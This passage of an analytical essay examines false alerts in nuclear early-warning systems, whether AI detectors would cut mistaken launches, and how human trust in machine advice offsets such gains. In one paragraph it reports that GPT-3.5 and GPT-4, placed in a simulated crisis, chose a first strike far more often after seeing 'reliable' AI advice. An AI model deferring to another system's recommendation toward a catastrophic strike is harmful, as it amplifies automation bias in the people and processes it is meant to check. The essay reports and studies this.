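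The estimate has some error because one year gives only about 53 alerts per detector. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, derived the error that remains however many shifts one makes, which here is √(1/52.56 + 1/52.56) = 20%. Counting real coincidences would take about 500 years to give an equally good estimate. With a third detector of the same quality, a single year of data would be enough to estimate a rate of one in 19,000 years, with an error of about 24%.

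The method also works for AI detectors. *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It applied 300 shifts to five days of data to build up about four years of noise. The predicted rates matched the coincidences in a separate five days of unshifted data. However, five days is only long enough to directly check rates of about one every few days or higher. Estimates of lower rates still rely on the assumption that the two detectors' noise is unrelated.

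Such low rates can therefore be established for any detector made of independent parts, as long as each part makes errors often enough for them to be counted.

### Estimates that were wrong by a factor of a million

Astronomers can check these estimates against their live alerts. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a catalogue of gravitational-wave observations, counts 114 high-significance alerts between April 2024 and January 2025, using a threshold of one false alert in 30 days. Astronomers later retracted nine. The threshold would allow about ten false alerts over that period, so the stated rate was about right. At most 105 of the 114 alerts (92%) were real, a high share because black holes collide often. If a nuclear warning system used the same threshold and there were one attack a century, about 0.08% of its alerts would be real.

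Much lower rates have been less reliable. In April 2024, one program estimated that noise would produce a signal like the one it had detected less than once in 100,000 years. It based this on a statistical model of the noise in each detector, rather than on shifted data. Later data filled in a region of the model where there had been few examples. Magee (2024) announced in *LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA S240422ed* that the lowest remaining estimate, from a different program, was about once in 35 days, a rate at least a million times higher.

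*SGNL* (2025) reports a worse case from a replay of 40 days of archived data. Two related programs gave the same signal false-alarm rates of one in 89 million years and one in 58 million years. The signal was probably a fault, because only one of the network's three detectors registered it, although all three were running, and its pattern matched a known type of noise. The programs produced similar, absurdly low rates because they modelled the noise in the same way.

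New kinds of noise cause similar trouble. In November 2019, astronomers searched the sky for days after LIGO issued an alert of a kind that it estimated noise would trigger only once in 12.7 years. In Live Science's *Mysterious Gravitational Wave Sparks Days-Long Hunt*, Christopher Berry, a member of the collaboration, explained that a glitch in one detector had happened to match ordinary noise elsewhere. He said the calculation of the error rate should allow for such matches, but doesn't always do so correctly when the noise is of a new type.

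### Shifting satellites against radars

A warning centre could likewise shift its satellite record by hours or days relative to its radar record, then count how often a false satellite track matched a false radar track in time, origin and course.

Time shifts would give a less accurate estimate if one detector had far fewer false alerts than the other. Satellites produce thousands of false tracks a month, while a good radar might produce very few false warnings. In an extreme case worked out by Wąs and colleagues, one detector produced a single false signal, and the error stayed at about 100% however many shifts they made. But a radar with few false warnings would still allow a low upper limit on the rate of joint false alerts. If the radar had none in a year, the rule of three would limit its rate to three a year. Combined with a satellite detector that had 52.56 false alerts a year, that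 gives at most 3 × 52.56 / 52,560 = 0.003 joint false alerts a year, or one in 333 years.

The length of the shift also matters, because some false alerts vary with the sun's position. If all the false alerts from both sensors fell in the same six hours of the day, random shifts would spread the matches over twenty-four hours and make the joint rate look four times too low. Shifting by whole days would correct this.

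No choice of shift can correct for common-cause failure. When one fault sets off two detectors together, shifting the records separates the two alerts and removes the evidence that they were connected. In the earlier example with a 1% shared cause, time-shifting would estimate 0.053 joint false alerts a year for two detectors and 0.00005 for three, which are too low by factors of 11 and 10,000.

Physicists met this problem when LIGO had two detectors side by side at its Washington site. According to *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009), shifting the detectors' data in time removes noise they are known to share, so the method underestimates false coincidences. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) states that, in general, the detectors' noise must be uncorrelated for the method to work.

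For the 2015 detection, Abbott et al. therefore looked for shared causes separately. Seismometers, magnetometers, radio receivers and other instruments monitor each site, and about 100,000 further channels record the state of the detector. The team had measured how the detectors respond to artificial disturbances, and concluded that any disturbance strong enough to imitate the signal would have shown up clearly on those instruments. Warning centres could similarly monitor their power supplies, communications, software and test schedules. This would catch many shared faults, but it would not quantify those that nobody was monitoring.

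Time-shifting can measure the rate of chance coincidences very well, but using independent sensors already makes those rare. Only the unshifted record can show how often shared faults cause joint false alerts. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without such an alert to show that the rate is below one a century.

### No attack to learn from

Physicists have tested their search for gravitational waves by secretly moving a detector's mirrors to imitate a wave, telling the analysts only that this might happen. The problem with measuring a missile-warning system's hit rate this way is that it would mean showing officers a false attack without telling them it was false, as NORAD did by accident in November 1979.

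Developers have three substitutes for a real nuclear attack. Missile tests show the actual weapons in flight, but usually one or a few at a time and often from known sites. Wars provide examples of large barrages, but all have been conventional so far. Simulations can include hundreds of missiles from silos and submarines, but they contain only what their designers assumed.

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues, as Scharre did, that the lack of training data is a basic obstacle. A system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved.

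Developers can teach software to recognise missile launches without ever having recorded an attack, which partly answers this problem. A missile's path follows from thrust, gravity and air resistance, and these are the same whether it carries a nuclear warhead or is flying in a test. LIGO is again the best precedent. Nobody had observed two black holes merging before 2015, but physicists had used general relativity to calculate about 250,000 possible signals, and the first real signal matched one of them. A search that assumed no particular waveform had already flagged it within three minutes.

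AI detectors can also learn from calculated signals. In *GW-FALCON*, Papigkiotis, Vardakas and Stergioulas (2026) trained neural networks on simulated gravitational waves for two planned observatories. Test accuracy was around 90% for one and above 97% for the other. These figures are probably optimistic, because the noise was also simulated and was much smoother than real detector noise.

US government laboratories reached a similar view about detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes, where real cases are also scarce. In *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*, Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021) write that expert knowledge and synthetic data had helped solve problems that were otherwise intractable. Participants warned that models relying on data alone would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild". Borders, Glenski and colleagues also caution that models are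 used in different conditions from those in which they were trained.

Physics can predict less about a nuclear attack than about a black-hole merger, because an attacker might jam radars, blind satellites, add decoys or use cruise missiles that fly low and change course to avoid detection. The laws of motion also cannot be used to determine whether a launch is an exercise, a mistake or the start of a war, so Messmer's objection still holds for any program that has to judge intent.

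The same is true of false alerts during a crisis, when forces move, operators are tense and an adversary may be interfering with sensors. If a detector got through a thirty-day crisis without a false alert, we could conclude from the rule of three only that false alerts in such conditions occur fewer than 3 × 365 / 30 = 36.5 times a year, or three times in thirty days. If the next crisis had a 1% chance of attack within a month, the precision of an alert could then be as low as 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 3) = 0.3%, even if the detector had never given a false alert in peacetime.

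## From a doubtful alert to a decision

If nobody can show in advance that alerts in a crisis will mostly be true, leaders will have to decide what to do about alerts that are probably false. Only some of those decisions are dangerous. Acting on an unlikely warning can be sensible if the action would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of an attack once officers have considered the alert and all their other evidence. They can take some action now or not take it. Acting when there is no attack causes a harm, C_false. Failing to act when there is an attack causes a different harm, C_miss. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × C_false and that of not acting is p × C_miss, so officers should act when

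p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

or, rearranged,

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. It is a probability of attack, unlike the score at which a detector raises an alert. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply the same rule to attack warning in the form of a likelihood ratio. A state should act when

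likelihood ratio > (P(no A) × C_false) / (P(A) × C_miss)

If C_false is ten times C_miss, the century example requires a ratio of 5,255,999 × 10, or about 53 million, but that detector's alerts have a ratio of 990.

Each action has its own threshold. The harms in this table are invented. The last column uses a precision of 1.1% for a threat assessment conference, based on an assumed rate of one attack a century.

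| Action | Assumed size of C_miss | Action threshold | Justified at 1.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the commander | 10,000 × C_false | 0.01% | Yes |
| Start the bombers' engines | 1,000 × C_false | 0.1% | Yes |
| Send the bombers into the air | 50 × C_false | 2% | No |
| Launch land-based missiles | 0.1 × C_false | 91% | No |

Waking a commander is worthwhile even if 99 of every 100 awakenings are needless. Launching on a 1.1% chance of attack would be justified only if the harm from waiting during a real attack (C_miss) were about 87 times the harm from a mistaken launch (C_false). A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, and it is hard to think of any harm from waiting that would be 87 times worse.

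The harms also change with circumstances. Bombers taking off on a quiet day waste fuel, but in a crisis the other side may see them as the start of an attack. Tension therefore raises p, and it also raises C_false for any action an adversary can observe.

The formula assumes the choice must be made at once, but officers can often wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) studies an analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must either alert a decision-maker or wait to learn more. Suppose officers think their data are equally likely to come from a faulty circuit, which would make p zero, or to be sound, which would make p 98%. The average is 49%, well below the launch threshold in the table. A call to the sensor site could move p to zero or to 98%, so it may be worth several of the remaining minutes.

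*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* asks how much uncertainty about the probabilities themselves should matter to a prudent decision-maker. In this example, only the 49% would matter if the officers had to choose at once. If they can wait, the gap between zero and 98% matters too, because it shows how much they could learn.

### What waiting costs

C_miss is only the extra harm that waiting causes, such as the loss of missiles on the ground or of the means to give orders. It excludes deaths from warheads already in flight, because retaliating before they land would not prevent those deaths.

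The difference can be large. Suppose a mistaken launch would lead to 100 million deaths and a real attack would also kill 100 million. Using the second figure as C_miss gives an action threshold of 50%. But if waiting would add harm equivalent to only 5 million deaths, C_miss should be 5 million, and the threshold rises to 100 / 105, or about 95%. Standley and colleagues estimate the cost of failing to counter an attack from combat deaths in past wars. That suits a defence that could prevent those deaths, but it would overstate the case for a retaliatory launch.

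C_miss depends mainly on what would survive an attack. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports simulations in which two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled four Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos. The attacks ranged from one warhead per silo to every ballistic missile Russia has deployed. The researchers ran each one 10,000 times and assumed that every Russian weapon worked perfectly. The smallest attack left about 205 silo-based missiles and the largest about 102. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines, and hundreds more for its bombers. If we leave out the bombers and count one warhead per silo-based missile, it would keep about 1,102 of 1,400 warheads after the largest attack, or 79%.

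The researchers argue that even this overstates the loss. They estimate that the United States would plan to aim about 300 of its 400 silo-based missiles at Russian silos and bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, the Russian silos would be empty, and the 102 surviving American missiles could cover the other targets. This argument is weaker if Russia attacks with only part of its force and keeps the rest in its silos, although more American missiles would then survive.

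Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* describes the argument that an attack might paralyse the command system, or leave it able to deliver only a much weaker retaliation. The silo simulations do not address this. If the argument is right, C_miss is larger than an estimate based only on surviving missiles, and better communications would reduce C_miss more than stronger silos would.

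The Soviet Union was willing to accept heavy losses so that it could wait before launching. According to Podvig, one Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet procedure normally required the General Staff to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before leaders gave a launch order.

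### The argument over launch on warning

Supporters of launch on warning care most about deterrence. The action threshold leaves deterrence out because the calculation begins after an alert has arrived. According to declassified records, Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the option could make an attack on American missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition (National Security Archive, 2019). As defense secretary, Brown later supported adding the option to the American war plan. The science adviser Richard Garwin also thought it would strengthen deterrence.

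Suppose a launch-on-warning policy deterred half of all attacks, cutting the rate from one a century to one every 200 years. It would prevent 0.005 attacks a year. If a mistaken launch did as much harm as an attack, the policy would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than 0.005 mistaken launches a year. With 0.857 false threat assessment conferences a year, leaders would have to launch on fewer than 1 in 171 of them.

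The halving is an overestimate if War on the Rocks is right that enough missiles would survive to retaliate anyway. An attacker would then expect retaliation under either policy, and launch on warning would make an American launch more likely only when the warning was false.

President Reagan tried to get the deterrent effect of launch on warning without the risk. His directive on nuclear planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do. Russia may be doing something similar. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use when there is reliable data of a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks such statements may be meant to complicate an attacker's plans, and do not show that launch on warning is Russia's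 preferred option. But to make the threat believable, a state needs forces and procedures that let it launch within minutes, and a frightened leader could use them.

Senior officials of both parties have opposed launch on warning. The National Security Archive quotes Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, calling it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Odom argued in 1979 that warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack, and that the planned response would hit empty Soviet silos. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly told a general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles. In terms of the formula, McNamara would rather have paid for more missiles, which would reduce C_miss, than accepted a lower action threshold.

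Since 2022, the US government has conceded part of the critics' case. It keeps the ability to launch under attack but says it does not rely on that ability for a credible response.

### False alerts multiplied by trust

The yearly rate of mistaken launches is f × q, where f is the false-alert rate and q is the chance that a false alert leads to a launch. With 0.857 false alerts a year and an assumed q of 1%, the rate is 0.0086 a year, or one mistaken launch in 117 years.

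If AI cuts false alerts fivefold, to 0.171 a year, and q stays at 1%, mistaken launches fall to one in 583 years. But if leaders trust the improved system so much more that q rises to 5%, the rate is 0.171 × 0.05 = 0.0086 a year, the same as before the improvement.

Leaders could reasonably trust an alert somewhat more, since precision would rise from 1.1% to 5.5%, but that is still far below a launch threshold of 91%. A leader who launched only when a calibrated probability of attack exceeded 91% would make at most about one mistaken launch for every ten correct ones, however many false alerts arrived. With one attack a century, that is less than one mistaken launch in 1,000 years. So q could be dangerously high only if leaders overestimated the probability of attack or misjudged the harm of waiting.

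### How people respond to alerts

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, could cause such an overestimate. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that the rarity of attacks encourages this bias. An algorithm that reports "no attack" day after day will be right, so its operators may come to think it more accurate than it is.

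To test this, a survey experiment put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. In each of five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment they believed came from a military AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the supposed AI gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

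Without AI advice, 8.8% of participants attacked. The rate was 31.4% among those whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises and 9.1% among those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so a few different decisions would have changed them noticeably.

Reliable advice made a mistaken strike about 3.6 times as likely. If q rose by that much in a real warning system, a fivefold cut in false alerts would reduce mistaken launches by only 29%, and a threefold cut would leave them 19% more common than before. The participants also had little reason to trust the AI. Even if it had been exactly right four times in a row, its error rate could still have been as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

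The experiment is better evidence that q can rise than of how far it would rise in practice. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and they were deciding whether to launch a first strike, not whether to retaliate. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the effect may be deference to any confident adviser. Presidents and generals might be more careful with real weapons, but years of good experience with a system, instead of four trials, might also make them trust it more.

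The same survey had larger effects when given to two language models. Reliable AI advice raised the share of strikes from 0% to 90% for GPT-3.5 and from 0% to 40% for GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The results still suggest that using one AI system to check another's warning may not remove the bias.

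Repeated false alarms have the opposite effect. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were true, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

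If leaders behaved like those students, q would equal precision, and cutting false alerts would barely reduce the rate of mistaken launches. At 0.857 false alerts a year, f × q would be 0.857 × 1.14% = 0.0098, or one mistaken launch in 102 years. At 0.171 a year, it would be 0.171 × 5.46% = 0.0094, or one in 107 years. Leaders would also ignore nearly 99% of real attacks at the higher false-alert rate. A President should not be expected to decide on nuclear war the way the students responded, but the calculation shows how q could rise by nearly the same factor as f falls without anyone becoming careless.

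Distrust of their warning systems seems to have protected Soviet officers from acting on false alarms. Podvig writes that operators knew the systems were unreliable and tended to read ambiguous signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one, or about 3%, obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Going on alert is a much smaller step than launching missiles, however. Officers might also be less inclined to doubt a more reliable system.

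People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that most of these misses disappeared if people could correct a hasty answer, so some of the effect comes from pressing the "no" button too quickly.

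By Sodders's figures, real events make up about 0.08% of the tracks that the Space Force examines, an even smaller share than in Wolfe's experiment. If trained operators react similarly to Wolfe's participants, they could dismiss real missiles the sensors had detected. Airport security services deal with this problem by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. Missile-warning centres could not safely do the same, because it would put test data into a live system.

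### The rocket that may have reached Yeltsin

In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket caused the best-known false alarm to reach a head of state. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the rocket's height and range seemed to match those of an American Trident missile. The Center says Russian nuclear forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase for communicating nuclear orders. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says Russia almost launched a nuclear attack.

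Podvig doubts most of this. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase, but no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it. Some evidence suggests that, the day after the launch, officials merely showed him how it worked. If the leaders did confer, they could at most have sent a preliminary command, not a launch order, and no account suggests that they sent one.

In both versions, nobody launched. If Yeltsin did consider the alarm, we have one case of a leader deciding whether to respond to a false warning, and he waited. One case is very little evidence about q, but some analysts have had to use it.

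### A model of mistaken nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues used that case in their model of a mistaken war between the United States and Russia. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could combine to cause it. They added the yearly rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplied the probabilities of conditions that must all hold.

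In a calm period, war requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, promotion of that alarm to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, leaders may also have to decide about an alarm from a single sensor if officers have not explained it in time. Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process and applied the American figures to both countries. These were the main inputs:

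| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 a year (probability 4/7) or 2 a year (3/7) | NORAD's record, 1977 to 1983 |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's record, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's estimates |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to explain a display-conference alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Wallace and colleagues and later work by Sennott |
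| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | 1 in 3 on average | One case without a launch (1995) |
| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

The model starts by treating every value of q, the probability that leaders launch, as equally likely from 0 to 1. If leaders then decline to launch in n cases, the average estimate of q is 1 / (n + 2), which is 1/2 with no cases and 1/3 with one. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never became a decision for Yeltsin, that famous near miss was less dangerous than thought, but the model's estimate of risk goes up, because it then has no case from a calm period and q rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

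Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values of the inputs. The median chance of a mistaken launch by either country was 0.009 a year, or about 1 in 110. The 90% range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350. If mistaken launches are possible only in a crisis, the median falls to 0.003. Thirty-seven years without a war caused by a mistaken launch do little to narrow these ranges, because they rule out only rates above about 8% a year. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the individual figures less weight than the ranges and trends.

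Reducing the assumed rate of false alarms lowered the estimated risk less than proportionally, mainly because of how the model estimates how often a threat assessment conference would be promoted. It uses the same 1 / (n + 2) rule, where n is the number of conferences so far that ended without promotion. At two conferences a year for 37 years, n is 74, and the expected number of promotions is 2 / 76 = 0.0263 a year. At one a year, n would be 37, and the expected number would be 1 / 39 = 0.0256. Halving the false alarms lowers the expected number of promotions by less than 3%, because it also halves the evidence that officers dismiss false alarms.

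This is a reasonable way to deal with an uncertain past, but it does not describe the effect of a future improvement. If 74 dismissals have already happened, they remain evidence after engineers install a better detector, so the chance of promotion stays at 1 / 76. Halving the false-alarm rate then halves the expected promotions to 0.0132 a year. The result is therefore not evidence that better detectors are futile. Trust could still offset the improvement by raising q, but the model does not include that effect.

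The 50% chance of a severe false alarm that Wallace and colleagues calculated for a long crisis is much more alarming, but it concerns a narrower question. Their estimate assumes that a crisis is under way and that both sides are ready to launch on warning, and it does not include the chance that leaders would actually launch. We can add the missing steps from the later model. A crisis has an average probability of 2.7% a year, and leaders launch half the time, so the yearly risk is

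0.027 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0067

This estimate lies between the median of 0.003 and the mean of 0.01 that Barrett and colleagues found for crises alone. The agreement only weakly supports either model's estimate, because the later model reuses much of the earlier one's data and method.

### More time and lower alert

Barrett and colleagues also modelled two ways of reducing q. Each country could keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast, so that submarine missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Or each could secretly take its forces off high alert half the time, so that a false alarm during those periods could not lead to a launch. The table gives the median yearly chance of a mistaken launch.

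| Measure | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving submarines helps because it gives officers more time to explain an alarm. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. When y is 3.5 minutes, the chance is 40% if officers have 3.25 minutes, which is typical for an American response to a submarine attack in a crisis. It falls to 0.3% if they have 20.25 minutes, which is typical for land-based missiles.

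AI could instead reduce y, the average time needed. If software halved it to 1.75 minutes, the 40% would fall to 16%. This may be easier to achieve than making false alerts rarer than attacks, and developers could measure the improvement on ordinary alarms. It would not help where there is no decision time, which in the model is the typical Russian position when American submarines are close.

Both measures depend on what the other side believes. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could gain surprise by breaking the promise, so the two sides would need a way to check that it was being kept. Lowering the alert level works only while the adversary cannot tell when it has been lowered.

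### Survivable forces and better displays

Making forces and communications harder to destroy lowers C_miss. If C_miss fell from a tenth of C_false to a hundredth, the launch threshold would rise from 91% to 99%. Fewer false alerts would then justify a launch, and leaders would have less reason to hurry. The silo simulations suggest that the United States may already be close to this position for its missiles, so the remaining gains probably lie in protecting the people and links that carry orders.

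A better display could lower q by correcting the estimate of p. Falcone and colleagues imagine a Space Force sergeant in 2028 whose new machine-learning tools report an incoming missile but do not show the raw data. The sergeant has under two minutes and no way to check the report. If the display showed the posterior and its inputs, an officer could compare a probability of 1.1% with the threshold for the proposed action.

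Showing the inputs may not be enough. In the North Korean experiment, participants could read all 25 indicators behind the AI's assessment, and nearly a third still followed it. More information could make matters worse. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis and amplify their cognitive blind spots.

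Letting people see the system fail worked better. In the same experiment, one obvious mistake by the AI removed almost all of the extra strikes. Exercises could easily include such failures. They would also provide some of the practice that real events do not, because nuclear decision-makers have little chance to learn from errors of calibration, as Chatham House notes. But officers might also learn to dismiss true warnings, so exercises would need to include simulated attacks that the software identifies correctly.

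### Rules for AI in launch decisions

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer proposes extending the commitment to all nuclear-armed states. This would prevent software from launching on its own alerts, the extreme case in which q is 100%. It would not prevent automation bias, because a person who follows the machine's advice is still making the decision. Humans made the decisions throughout the recent interception of the Chinese ship, and it still went ahead until shortly before the boarding.

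The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Such a review could look for faults that raise the false-alert rate, f, and for habits of trust that raise q. Ideally it would examine both together, because a team that measured only f might approve a system that did not make mistaken launches rarer.

### Delaying the order

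Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", a policy proposed by James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. After a warning, the President could order a delayed retaliation, which forces would carry out even if the President then died or lost contact. The President would cancel the order if the warning proved false. Falcone and colleagues would have the President wait for stronger evidence, such as agreement from more sensors or confirmation that weapons had exploded.

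The policy changes both sides of the calculation. It lowers C_miss, because killing the President would no longer prevent retaliation. It also adds a step between a false alert and a launch, so that the yearly rate of mistaken launches becomes

f × (chance of a delayed order) × (chance that nobody cancels it)

Suppose there are 0.857 false alerts a year, one in ten leads to a delayed order, and cancellation fails 1% of the time. A mistaken launch would then happen about once every 1,170 years, compared with once every 117 years when q is 1%. But leaders may give an order more readily if they believe they can cancel it. If every false alert led to a delayed order, mistaken launches would again happen about once every 117 years.

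The multiplication also assumes that failed cancellations are independent of false alerts. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might send convincing false signals through several systems and then cut communications, though they expect the delay and alternative channels to make this difficult. The circuit that failed by accident in June 1980 corrupted NORAD's messages to other command posts, and a similar fault might both create a false alert and block the order to stand down.

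Designers could make the order lapse unless the President renewed it, so that a broken link would stop the launch. But then an attack that killed the President would also stop the launch.
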